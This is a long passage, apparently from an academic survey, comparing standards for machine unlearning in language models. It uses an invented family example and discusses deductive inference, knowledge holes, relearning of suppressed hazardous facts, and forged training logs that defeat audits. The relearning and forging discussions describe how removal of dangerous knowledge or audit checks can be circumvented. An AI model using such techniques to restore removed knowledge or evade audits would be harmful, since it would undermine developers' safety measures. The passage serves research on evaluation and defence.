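Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *UnUnlearning* about any knowledge a developer wants to forbid. A model that never saw the forbidden material is as clean as unlearning can make it, but it may still have all the components needed to infer that material. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks when describing retraining, because it removes only the documents that somebody has listed. The knowledge may survive in unlisted documents or in patterns that no single document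 contains.

If a never-trained model can fail a test, Yoon and colleagues argue that the test measures compliance with a policy rather than unlearning. Those who want the fact to be impossible to derive conclude instead that the never-trained model is the wrong reference, or that the developer chose too small a forget set.

They also disagree about how to decide what belongs in the forget set. If a removal request covers only the documents a person names, the never-trained model counts as a success. If it covers a fact, the forget set must also include the other documents from which that fact can be derived.

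### Whose rules and whose reasoning?

A fact is derivable only relative to a set of rules, and even sensible rules can be challenged. The rule in Wu and colleagues' leading example implies that Wyatt Ross is Camila's child, which is false if he is Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. One of their rules, as printed, implies that a man is the child of his wife's parents, though this may be a slip. If we dropped every rule that has exceptions, many facts would no longer be derivable and would count as deeply unlearned without any change to the model.

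Using a language model as the judge avoids fixed rules but makes the result depend on the judge. Since o4-mini missed some inferences that the PhD students made, a better reasoner would presumably recover more targets from the same graphs, so an unchanged model could pass with one judge and fail with a stronger one. The result also depends on the cut-off for uncertainty. When *Do LLMs Really Forget?* counted only the facts that the model held most confidently, unlearning appeared more effective, because the judge no longer had the weaker evidence to use.

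What the user already knows also matters. Someone who has met Ivo and Lena knows they are siblings and needs the model only for the name of Ivo's mother. An acquaintance who also knows Mara needs nothing from the model. If the test allowed for everything any user might know, almost any remaining fact could be the missing premise for inferring some deleted fact.

Defenders of the view can reply that every security claim assumes a particular attacker. A manufacturer can say that its lock withstands a crowbar without claiming that it withstands a drill. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* includes such an assumption in its definition of success, which requires a named judge to rate the target's inferability at or below a stated limit. This reply is fair for comparing methods, since they all face the same judge. But a developer who tells the family that the fact is gone is promising more than such a test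 can support.

### The loss of permitted knowledge

Deep unlearning often requires a developer to delete facts that nobody objected to, such as the fact that Lena's brother is Ivo. The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues show that it often also damages facts that played no part in any deduction.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss damage of this kind. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for "knowledge holes", harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They tested four methods, three of which removed harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. The fourth, RMU, removes knowledge of hazardous biology by disturbing the model's internal activity when it processes text on the subject.

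The researchers searched in two ways. First, they had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forgotten material. Then they used reinforcement learning to train another model to find questions on any topic that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept only those that drew the worst possible answers during the search. Before the final test, they removed questions that were invalid or that the forgotten material could help answer. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

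With RMU, 98.7% of the answers to questions from the second search scored 1. The search had selected these 75 questions because the unlearned model failed on them, so the figure shows that holes exist but not how common they are. The 105 questions written around keywords give a better idea of what a user interested in neighbouring topics might meet. On those, 45.7% of the answers scored 1, while none of the original model's answers did. The unlearned model could no longer explain coherently how virology relates to fields such as medicine and molecular biology. Yet its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

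Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the holes left by one of the other methods. Training the unlearned model on the questions it had failed improved its answers to them but also brought back harmful content. In one version, a classifier flagged 90% of the model's responses to the harmful prompts, up from none. Adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again left new holes elsewhere. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar losses in models that also process images.

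None of this tested deep unlearning, because the forget sets contained harmful text rather than the premises of a deduction. It is still indirectly relevant, because if removing a subject damages the knowledge around it, also removing the supporting facts can damage the knowledge around those facts. The experiment on Gemma is consistent with this. When gradient ascent removed all the supporting facts, the model lost its reasoning ability and its knowledge of neighbouring facts, although its MMLU score only fell from 76.0% to 73.8%.

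Supporters of deep unlearning can answer that better methods will reduce the loss of other facts, and the results for selective removal give them some grounds for this. Better methods could prevent accidental losses, but deep unlearning by definition involves removing premises. Someone has to decide whether preventing the model from deriving who Lena's mother is justifies deleting a true and permitted fact about Ivo. Many people would accept such a loss to remove a dangerous recipe, but it is much harder to justify for an ordinary family record.

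### Removing knowledge or controlling answers

Derivable facts may call for a different remedy. Shumailov and colleagues divide a model's knowledge into axioms, which are its basic facts, and theorems, which it can derive from them. In their example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer makes the model forget tigers completely. The model must still keep "big" and "striped", because it needs them for zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again, even though it no longer has a concept of them. The researchers call this "ununlearning".

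The developer would have to delete the axioms to prevent the derivation by removal, and that would also remove the zebra. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not enough to keep a model from using forbidden knowledge, and that developers also need to filter what users ask and what the model answers. They limit this argument to content a developer wants to forbid and explicitly exclude privacy, so it applies to the family only by analogy.

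Bogen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the difference between observed and latent information. Observed information consists of items in the training data, such as a photograph or a document with a phone number in it. A developer can find these and leave them out before training. Latent information consists of patterns that the model learns across many items, so there is no item to delete. A developer can remove every unlicensed picture of Spider-Man, but the model may still be able to draw him from what it has learned about costumes, colours and other superheroes. Removing all comic books, all spiders, everything red and blue and every human figure might prevent this, but removing that much would be absurd. Bogen and colleagues therefore think that suppressing outputs is often more suitable for latent information. If a company has already inferred something about a person and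 stored it, however, that inference is a new item of data, which the company can delete in the ordinary way.

This objection is a good one where the developer runs the model and can check every answer before a user sees it. It is weaker where people can download the weights, because they can run the model without the filter. Filters also have drawbacks. To block the name of Lena's mother, the developer may have to keep a record of the fact that the family wanted deleted. Shumailov and colleagues add that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

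Developers who use filters still have to consider derivability. A filter that blocks the question "Who is Lena's mother?" but allows questions about Lena's brother and Ivo's mother lets anyone who asks both deduce the answer. The developer has to decide which combinations of answers reveal the fact, and a deductive closure is useful for that even if nobody deletes anything from the model.

### The verdict on A, B and C

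Models A and C both fail. If we again assume that a model either has an answer or guesses at random, A's score of 61% means that it can produce about 96 of the 200 deleted facts without guessing, and C's score of 82% means that it can produce about 152. This view counts retained and inferred facts alike, so A fails even though it scores only slightly higher than the never-trained model. The never-trained model also fails, because it can produce 88 of the facts without guessing.

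Model B's score of 27% on the 200 questions is no better than guessing, so B passes if success means only that the model itself does not give the answer. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, those questions are not enough, and the developer would also have to ask B who Ivo's mother is, who Lena's brother is, and so on for the premises of every deleted fact. If B still answers these correctly, the deleted facts are still in the closure and B fails too. If it cannot answer them, B passes, but it has also lost facts from documents that nobody asked the developer to remove.

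## The view that the whole subject, or the answer itself, sets the comparison

A developer who wants a model to forget how to make a nerve agent cares little which web pages the model learned it from. If the developer lists 500 pages and 5,000 others cover the same chemistry, a model never trained on the 500 will still know it. But deleting every fact from which a good chemist could work out the recipe would also remove a lot of ordinary chemistry. Two proposed standards lie between these extremes. Triantafillou and colleagues use as their reference a model that never saw any example of the subject. Deeb and Roger count a fact as gone when the weights no longer depend on it.

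### Listed examples and whole subjects

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish training from learning. Training reduces a model's errors on a finite set of examples, while learning reduces its errors on the whole range of cases those examples came from, including cases the model has never seen. They distinguish untraining from unlearning in the same way. Untraining undoes the effect of training on particular examples, while unlearning, in their narrower sense, undoes what the model learned about the concept those examples represent.

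Their definition of untraining is the (ε, δ)-unlearning described earlier, with a model trained on D∖S as the reference. To define unlearning they need one more set. Let S_full be all the examples in the training data D that show a certain concept or behaviour. The forget set S contains some representative examples of it, so S is part of S_full. An algorithm U unlearns the concept if

U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full),

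where A is again the training algorithm. "Indistinguishable" means that the two procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models, and the researchers leave the exact measure of closeness open. The developer supplies the same forget set for either goal. For unlearning, however, the algorithm has to generalise from the examples to everything else of the same kind.

They illustrate this with a model that has learned to classify shapes, including several circles and a few stars. The forget set contains two of the circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it can learn about circles from the others. It gets the star wrong, because too few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning of the concept "circle or star", the model gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set. This assumes that a model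 that has never seen a circle or a star would misclassify them all. If such a model could still classify some of them correctly, the unlearned model should too.

The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every example of the concept, because D∖S and D∖S_full are then the same data. They could also coincide if removing only some of the examples left the model unable to learn anything about the concept, but Triantafillou and colleagues do not expect this to happen in practice.

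When the list is incomplete, the two goals can require very different changes. A differentially private model hardly depends on any single example, so its developer can untrain an example by leaving the model unchanged. Unlearning the concept behind that example, however, may require removing an ability the model has mastered. In work on hazardous knowledge, researchers often cannot see a large language model's training data, so their forget sets may include texts the model was never trained on. Untraining such a text would mean doing nothing, so these experiments only make sense as attempts at unlearning.

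Triantafillou and colleagues consider untraining appropriate for deleting personal records on request and for removing mislabelled examples or particular copyrighted passages. They consider unlearning appropriate for removing dangerous knowledge, artistic styles and hidden triggers, because the developer has only a sample of the relevant material. An algorithm designed for one purpose may be useless for the other. They cite a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues in which algorithms that worked when developers had found all the corrupted training data failed catastrophically when they had found only some of it.

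The two goals also need different tests. A membership inference attack on the forget set is a reasonable test of untraining but a poor test of unlearning, because it could fail on every listed document while the model retained information about the subject from unlisted ones. An attack on the unlisted documents might then succeed.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, pursue a similar goal by editing the training data. They treat the unwanted subject and the material to keep as two probability distributions, p₁ and p₂, and look for an edited dataset whose distribution p satisfies KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the second distribution predicts samples from the first, so p has to predict the unwanted material badly and the wanted material well. The developer need not delete every unwanted sample. In tests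 on toxic comments, spam, images and artificial data, deleting the samples least like the wanted material matched the effect of random deletion with 15–72% fewer deletions. But the developer chooses the distance α, so a dataset can meet both conditions and still contain some of the subject.

### What zero mutual information requires

Deeb and Roger's standard requires neither a list of documents nor a second model for comparison. Their two-worlds test asks whether the final weights would differ if the answer to a question had been different. Let Y be the answer to a yes-or-no question and W the weights after unlearning. The mutual information between them is

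I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | W).

H(Y) is our uncertainty about the answer before we look at the weights, and H(Y | W) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. If we can always read the answer off the weights, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the weights let us guess either answer correctly 75% of the time, 0.81 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits. The mutual information is zero only if the best possible inspection of the weights leaves the odds at 50:50.

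This is much stricter than requiring a model to answer wrongly, because it covers every way of reading the weights, including ways nobody has invented yet. The condition also depends on what the weights must be independent of. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, consider independence from a set of harmful documents drawn separately from the safe ones. A model that never trained on those documents automatically meets this condition, yet it may have learned to do the harmful task from safe data. Deeb and Roger require independence from the answer itself, whichever document it came from.

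Nobody can calculate the mutual information between a real fact and a large model, because that would require training many models in worlds where the fact was different. Deeb and Roger therefore designed an indirect test.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

The test needs a set of facts where knowing some does not help anyone guess the rest. The researchers try to unlearn all of these facts, then retrain the unlearned model on four fifths of them, called T, and question it about the remaining fifth, called V. If the facts in V are gone from the model, retraining on T cannot bring them back. If the unlearning method only taught the model to suppress its knowledge, retraining on T may undo the suppression for all the facts, including those in V.

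Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts that their models had learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The first set was the years of major twentieth-century events. The second was questions from MMLU, grouped so that T and V had no subject in common. The third came from the biology and cybersecurity sections of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, which they cut from 3,260 questions to 785 to remove overlapping ones. A fourth set paired invented people with random birth years, which they taught the models by fine-tuning. Each fifth contained 157 facts.

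They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama-3-8B. The first, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The second is RMU, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. The main comparison used settings that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%.

To measure how much knowledge came back, the researchers also retrained the original model on T, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on V by the original's. For facts from pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, accuracy on the years of events was still high after retraining.

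Two checks support their reading of these results. In the first, they took a model that had never learned the invented birth years and retrained it on four fifths of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not far above the 25% chance level, so the retraining itself had taught it little or nothing about those. In the second, they taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning method on only the second half, so the facts had to still be present. Unlearning cut accuracy on the forget set from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

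Ordinary unlearning worked much better on the birth years than on facts from pretraining. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers both had recovery rates below 35%, although the rate for RMU remained high. A model that had lost the facts completely would still guess about a quarter of the answers correctly, so a rate below 35% is close to the lowest possible to expect.

An earlier version of the experiment gave the opposite result for birth years because some names appeared twice with different dates. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, reported the correction and warned that benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts, such as *TOFU*, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. One reader suggested that random birth years are easy to remove because nothing connects them to each other. Roger thought this plausible, but replied that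 the methods failed to remove the exact years of real events, which also seem unconnected.

The test can show that information remains, but it cannot prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Another reader worried that the test is too strict, suggesting that even if somebody removed all knowledge of Harry Potter from a model, a Harry Potter-shaped hole might remain, and a little training on the subject might let the model recover the rest. Roger answered that such a hole would not make him confident that nobody could extract the information. The choice of facts also weakens the objection, because if nothing in T helps to predict V, a hole from which the model can reconstruct V must itself contain information about V.

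Later experiments have mostly confirmed the original finding. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) applied the same test and found that most methods let the model regain much of its accuracy, though the paper's own method did better. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) suggests that models recover because current methods add a single shared mechanism that inhibits the unwanted answers. Retraining on a few facts removes that mechanism, which restores the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same division into T and V to compare newer methods. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a model treated with RMU relearned its forget set in 50 training steps, compared with 350 for a filtered model.

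Retraining can also raise accuracy on the forget set by repairing a model's general abilities. In one case in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), unlearning had severely damaged those abilities. Retraining raised accuracy on the forget set by about 17 percentage points, but general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%, so the retraining had partly repaired the whole model. A repaired model can answer questions with unguessable answers only if its weights retained the information, but restoring its ability to reason may be enough for answers it can infer.

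Slow relearning would not prove the opposite either. Rosati and colleagues show that even zero mutual information does not guarantee slow relearning.

### Deduced, guessed or copied

Neither standard was designed for the invented family, but their definitions imply whether each way a model might know that Mara is Lena's mother counts as an unlearning failure. The table also includes the standard from the second section, which compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the listed documents.

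| How the model gets the fact | Reference never trained on the listed documents | Reference never trained on the subject | Weights independent of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduces it from retained facts | Allowed | Allowed if enough of the premises lie outside the subject | Not allowed |
| Guesses it from general regularities | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the regularities do not depend on the answer |
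| Learned it from an unlisted document | Allowed | Not allowed if the document belongs to the subject | Not allowed |

Independence from the answer conflicts most sharply with the dataset standard in the case of the deduction. Suppose that Lena's mother is either Mara or Nora, with equal probability, and that Ivo is Lena's full brother in both cases. The developer removes the 200 documents perfectly, so the unlearned model is like a never-trained one. The retained documents still name Ivo's mother, who is Mara in one case and Nora in the other. If the model reliably learns that name, we can recover it from the weights and know who Lena's mother is. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the highest possible value, even though the deleted documents no longer have any influence on the model.

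Independence can be even harder to achieve than deep unlearning. The developer could take the fact out of the deductive closure by deleting the statement that Ivo and Lena are siblings. But the weights would still contain the name of Ivo's mother, which would still vary with the answer.

Deeb and Roger exclude facts that anyone could guess from the rest of the training data, so their test doesn't cover the family fact. We could extend the standard by counting only the information that the weights add to the retained documents, I(W; Y | R), where R is the retain set. But the retained documents already establish who Lena's mother is, so this quantity is zero for every model, including the original, which memorized the deleted documents. Under the extended standard, neither deducing the fact nor retaining a memory of it would count as a failure.

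Guessing is different because a model can guess correctly even when its weights contain no information about the particular answer. Suppose a question about Lena Varga offers four possible mothers, and only one is called Varga. A model that has learned that relatives often share a surname will choose her. It would make the same choice, and be wrong, if another woman were the mother and the training data were otherwise unchanged. The subject standard also allows the guess, because Triantafillou and colleagues only require the unlearned model to do no better than one that never trained on the concept.

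A stray obituary that names Lena's mother is easier to classify. The obituary is not on the developer's list, so a never-trained model may learn from it. But it is still an example of the subject, so the subject standard requires the unlearned model to lose what it learned there. Independence requires this too, because the obituary would have named Nora if she had been the mother.

### Where the subject ends

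If the subject is everything about these families, including Ivo, the reference for models A, B and C is the filtered model, which scored 31%. A scored 61% and C scored 82%, so both fail by a wide margin, as would the never-trained model. B scored 27%, which is close enough to the reference to pass on these questions.

To pass completely, B would also have to behave like the filtered model in other tests, such as retraining on some of the family facts. Deeb and Roger's version of that test would have to change here, because family facts help to predict one another, so even the filtered model would improve on the remaining questions after learning some of the answers. The developer would have to retrain both models on the same facts and see whether B improved more.

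These verdicts change if we define the subject more narrowly, as only the documents that state one of the 200 facts, whether or not they are on the list. The developer then has to remove the obituary and other stray copies, but may keep the documents about Ivo. The never-trained model knew 88 answers without guessing. If 20 of them came from stray copies, a model trained without those copies would know 68 and correctly guess about 33 of the other 132, for a score of about 51%. A has 21 more correct answers than that and probably still fails. B has 47 fewer, so it now fails for having lost too much.

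Triantafillou and colleagues leave open where a subject ends. They say that developers may be unable to list every example of a subject in practice, and that a partial forget set does not pick out a single concept. A few documents about Lena's parents could represent Lena, her family or parenthood in general. Some abilities may have no natural set of examples. A model can learn to detect edges from many different images, so it is unclear which images a developer should leave out to train a reference model. The researchers exclude such abilities from their definition.

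Work on distributional unlearning also leaves someone else to decide where the boundary of a subject lies. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, recast unlearning as a problem of telling two distributions apart, but they assume that an earlier process has already supplied samples of the unwanted and the wanted material. Deeb and Roger need no boundary around a subject because they test individual facts. But they have to find facts that do not help to predict one another, and they say their test does not cover abilities such as coding.

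Under the subject standard, the dispute about inference therefore becomes a dispute about what the subject includes. If the subject includes only the listed documents, the standard is the same as untraining. If it includes every document that supplies a premise, the result comes close to deep unlearning, with the same loss of permitted facts.

Roger sees a similar difficulty with filtering. A filter strict enough to stop a large model from guessing forbidden facts may also harm its performance on neighbouring tasks. Like Shumailov and colleagues, he thinks developers also need other defences, such as monitoring. He expects that as models become more capable, they will be able to rediscover more information, or relearn more from a user's prompt.

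## Whether there is one never-trained model to compare with

The never-trained standard compares an unlearned model with one that was never trained on the text to be forgotten. In the family example, the never-trained model's score was given as 58%. A real developer has to decide exactly which text to leave out, train the model or find a substitute, and choose how to question it. If reasonable people make these choices differently and get very different scores, the standard does not give a single verdict.

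### Deleted text that comes back

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) retrained models from scratch, as the standard requires. They began with four models of 350 million, 774 million, 1.6 billion and 2.8 billion parameters (weights), each trained on the same 33.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether its most likely continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 sequences and the largest 175,813. The researchers then deleted the completed sequences from the data, trained a new model of the same size on the rest, and tried the same prompts again.

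They removed any 50-token stretch of the training data that shared at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with a sequence on their list. With n set to 50, this removed only exact copies, about 0.05% of the data, and the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. With n set to 5, that figure fell to about 1%, but the filter removed about 31% of the data, including a lot of unrelated text.

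The surviving completions had ordinary explanations. Many of the deleted sequences had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. One surname website, for instance, uses the same questions about family origin and coat of arms for the Irish McSweeneys and the English Ragsdales. A model that has learned the template only has to copy the surname from the prompt. Other deleted sequences shared shorter stretches with the remaining text. A filter with n set to 20 keeps a passage that shares 19 consecutive tokens with a deleted one, and a model may be able to piece the original together from such passages. The rest were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that stretch.

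As the filter became stricter, the surviving completions shifted from meaningful text, such as famous quotations, to patterns. GPT-2 XL, an older public model trained on different data, could also complete a larger share of them, which suggests that they depended less on any particular source. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text similar to a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates every time. They found no sequence that a model had produced through more creative generalisation, although even their largest model is small by current standards.

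They also showed that someone can deliberately get around such a filter. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In some versions they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on corrupted versions of one text, a model with only 500 million parameters could complete the original word for word. By the n-gram rule, the model had never trained on that text, but its training data contained the information.

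### The dispute about near-duplicates

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, object that training a model on a near-duplicate of a text in effect trains it on that text. In their view, Liu and colleagues left near-duplicates of training text among the sequences they treated as unseen, so a model that completes one of these may have memorized it. Cooper and colleagues propose a broader definition of training data, which includes any sequence within a chosen distance, such as a few changed tokens, of a training sequence of the same length. They test for memorization by comparing a sequence with similar text that was certainly not in the model's training data, using a statistical test with a known false-alarm rate.

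The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Liu and colleagues describe many of the surviving sequences as de facto members of the training set, and they blame the n-gram definition for missing them. But they looked for near-duplicates of only a few sequences, so their search does not show how much of the 40% near-duplicates explain. Cooper and colleagues base their reply on the design of the experiment and do not give that number either. Their objection does succeed against citing the 40% as evidence that models often produce long passages without having trained on similar text.

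It does not remove the difficulty for the never-trained standard. If a developer deletes exactly the listed texts and retrains, the resulting reference model can still complete up to 40% of them. If the developer also deletes everything with a five-token overlap, the reference model completes about 1%, but it loses nearly a third of its training data. Cooper and colleagues' preferred definition needs a similar choice, because somebody has to set the distance within which two texts count as the same. In the family example, removing 20 stray copies of the facts lowered the reference figure from 58% to about 51%.

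Yoon and colleagues could answer that the list makes the reference definite, since anything not on it belongs to the retain set. It does, but whoever draws up the list still has to decide whether a lightly edited copy of a listed document is the same document, and that decision resembles the ones that Yoon and colleagues classify as policy.

### How much two never-trained models differ

Even with the retain set fixed, two training runs produce different models. Cho and colleagues measured the difference by training never-trained models for *TOFU* with three random seeds, which set the random choices in training. They asked each model about the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author. One model gave the answer "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30%, another about 6%, and the third about 0.2%. All three gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a fairly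 high probability, about 15%, 41% and 18%.

A developer who retrained once and took the most likely answer as the target would therefore be copying an answer that depended partly on chance. Across many answers, however, the never-trained models resembled one another far more than any unlearned model resembled them. In experiments on image generators, Cho and colleagues used FADE, their measure of distance between models, to compare pairs of never-trained models that differed only in their seeds. The distances were 0.27 for Monet's style, 1.03 for Picasso's and 1.92 for Van Gogh's. Four unlearning methods produced models that were between 149 and 342 from the never-trained ones, while the original model's distance was between 84 and 108.

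An unlearned model is therefore close enough if it differs from never-trained models by no more than those models differ from each other across seeds. None of the five methods that Cho and colleagues tried on *TOFU* met this standard.

This works less well for a single fact. If one never-trained model in five can deduce that Mara is Lena's mother, four out of five developers who retrained only once would conclude that the deduction is impossible and treat a correct answer from an unlearned model as leftover memory. They would need several retrained models to find out that the answer could be an inference, which would make an already expensive reference several times more expensive.

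Comparing the unlearned model with several never-trained models does not help if the developer uses only one prepared answer. *TOFU*'s forget quality fell sharply when Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrased answers with the original wording, because unlearning had lowered the probability of the paraphrases to about the level in a never-trained model, while the original wording was still very likely. The score also dropped when they repeated the comparison after unlearning 10% of the data instead of 1%.

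The score can also be high when a model has lost too much. The inverted hinge loss method seemed to achieve nearly perfect forget quality when it removed 10% of the invented authors. But when asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, its model repeated the word "the", whereas a model that had never encountered the family would name a plausible profession. The models produced by the five unlearning methods all gave probabilities of about one in a million or less to each of the ten answers that one never-trained model found most likely. A score based only on the prepared answers can't reveal this problem, because that requires knowing what a never-trained model would guess instead.

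### Weights that other data could have produced

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different sets of training data can lead to the same weights, so no one can tell from the weights alone which data produced them. This is a problem for the many researchers who judge unlearning by whether the weights are close to those of a retrained model.

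At each step, the training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Two different batches can produce almost the same average. Suppose a developer has to remove one person's record and has kept a log of the training. The developer can replace every logged batch that contained the record with one that lacks it but would have caused nearly the same step. The altered log then describes a training run that never used the record but ends at the weights the developer already has. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and report that it is possible with standard models and datasets.

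They compare the model to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. When one friend asks for his bricks back, the builder paints them to look like another friend's and says he never used the first friend's bricks. An auditor could try to catch a forged log by repeating each step. But the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different hardware, so the auditor would have to allow for small differences, and a good enough forgery stays within that allowance.

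If unlearning means only that the weights could have come from training without the record, then the developer meets the definition by doing nothing. That is a good reason to reject such a definition, but a weaker objection to the (ε, δ) definition, which compares how often two procedures produce models of a given kind. In the earlier illustration, 2% of never-trained models scored above 70% on the family questions. A single unlearned model that scored 75% could therefore have arisen without the 200 documents, but a method that produced such models every time would still fail. Someone forging a log also chooses batches deliberately, whereas ordinary training usually selects them at random, so the forged log may describe a run that would almost never happen.

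Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm, not of the weights it produces, and compare it to differential privacy in this respect. Their argument also means that if a developer presents a model as the never-trained reference, outsiders cannot verify from its weights or an ordinary training log that it was trained without the data. Thudi and colleagues therefore want procedures that outsiders can audit, and suggest verifiable computation, in which a company supplies proof that it ran a particular program.

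Forging a model's answers may be harder than forging its training steps. Liu and colleagues see their corrupted texts as an attempt to forge answers. They succeeded with data constructed for the purpose, but not with natural text.

### The same ability and the same conditions

By definition, a never-trained model has the same size and training procedure as the original. This definition doesn't specify how long either model may reason before it answers, whether it may search the web, or how many attempts it gets, all of which affect what a model can infer.

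Suppose the developer's never-trained model scored 58% when it had to answer the family questions immediately. If it can write out its reasoning first, it can recall the two facts about Ivo in turn and combine them, so its score might rise to 75%. Model A scored 61% without reasoning and might reach 77% with it. If the developer compares that 77% with the old 58%, A seems to have kept a great deal of memory, although the difference is only two points when both models reason first.

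Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model has a probability p of producing a fact on each independent attempt, its probability of producing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A never-trained model that makes a deduction 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of making it at least once in 50 attempts. An investigator who gets the answer once in 50 attempts on an unlearned model therefore learns little, unless a never-trained model also had 50 attempts. Web search makes the comparison even less informative, because if both models can find the obituary online, both will name Lena's mother, whatever their weights contain.

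Larger models can also infer more than smaller ones from the same material. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 500 million to 9 billion parameters on corrupted texts, the larger ones were generally better at recovering the original. But in their deletion experiment, the share of surviving completions was fairly stable across model sizes, possibly because copying a near-duplicate or continuing a simple pattern takes little skill. A reference score from an older, weaker model is therefore likely to be too low for a newer one when the answer takes some reasoning.

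Yoon and colleagues' general definition can include these conditions. It requires a measure of distance between the unlearned and never-trained models, and a maximum allowed distance. When the measure concerns behaviour, the developer also has to specify which prompts the models receive and the rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. The developer should also specify the reasoning time, tools and number of attempts.

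### Cheaper stand-ins

Few developers can afford to retrain a large language model even once, so they need something cheaper to compare with. With any substitute, they will misjudge whether a never-trained model could infer certain facts.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint from before the family documents entered the training data was not trained on them, but it also lacks everything the model learned later, which may include the documents about Ivo and much of its skill at reasoning. It would then miss deductions that a never-trained model could make, and might score closer to the filtered model's 31% than to 58%, which would make Model A wrongly appear to have failed. This matters little if the forget set came at the very end of training, but facts from the web are usually scattered throughout.

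A smaller model trained on the retain set has seen the right documents, but it will miss deductions that need more skill than it has, and it will probably have memorized fewer of the premises. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the largest original model completed more than twice as many training sequences as the smallest. A small model may be a better guide to text that survives in near-duplicates, since the share of surviving completions changed little with model size.

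Another option is to repeat only the fine-tuning stage, starting from the same base model but leaving out the forget set. *TOFU* and *MUSE* do this. It works well for invented authors, because the base model cannot have encountered them. But if the base model was already trained on the material, the retrained model will keep some of the memory that unlearning is supposed to remove. That memory will then look like legitimate inference. This may be why the original and never-trained models scored alike when researchers repeated the Harry Potter test with newer base models.

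The Van Gogh experiment has the same weakness. Cho and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator trained on a large collection of web images that very probably included Van Gogh's paintings. For their reference models, they left his style out of only the fine-tuning data. The brown and blue images with wavy backgrounds may therefore partly reflect Van Gogh's paintings from the original training.

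The approach that takes the least compute needs no second model. Mirlach and colleagues set the target for their forgotten images by averaging the original classifier's predictions on unseen images with the same mix of classes. The forget set still influences that classifier, but they expected the averaging to weaken this influence. Their comparison with a retrained classifier supported this when the forgotten images were a random sample.

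A random sample of images usually leaves many similar ones in the retain set, so the unseen images are a fair comparison. The invented family is a harder case because the equivalent test would be to ask the original model about a family that appears nowhere in its training data. The model would have no premises from which to deduce that family's relationships, so the reference would be too low, and a correct deduction about Lena through Ivo would be mistaken for memory. The reference could also be too high. If the 200 documents taught the original model how to reason about siblings, it will use that skill on the unfamiliar family too, and the reference would then include an ability that a never-trained model might lack.

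### When an imperfect reference is good enough

A stand-in with a known bias can still settle some cases. Suppose a smaller model is certain to make fewer of the family deductions than a true never-trained model. If an unlearned model scores no higher than the smaller one, it isn't getting more answers right than a never-trained model would. If it scores higher, the extra answers could come from memory or better reasoning. When the reference model still holds some of the removed material, a score above it is strong evidence of leftover memory, but an equal score is little reassurance.

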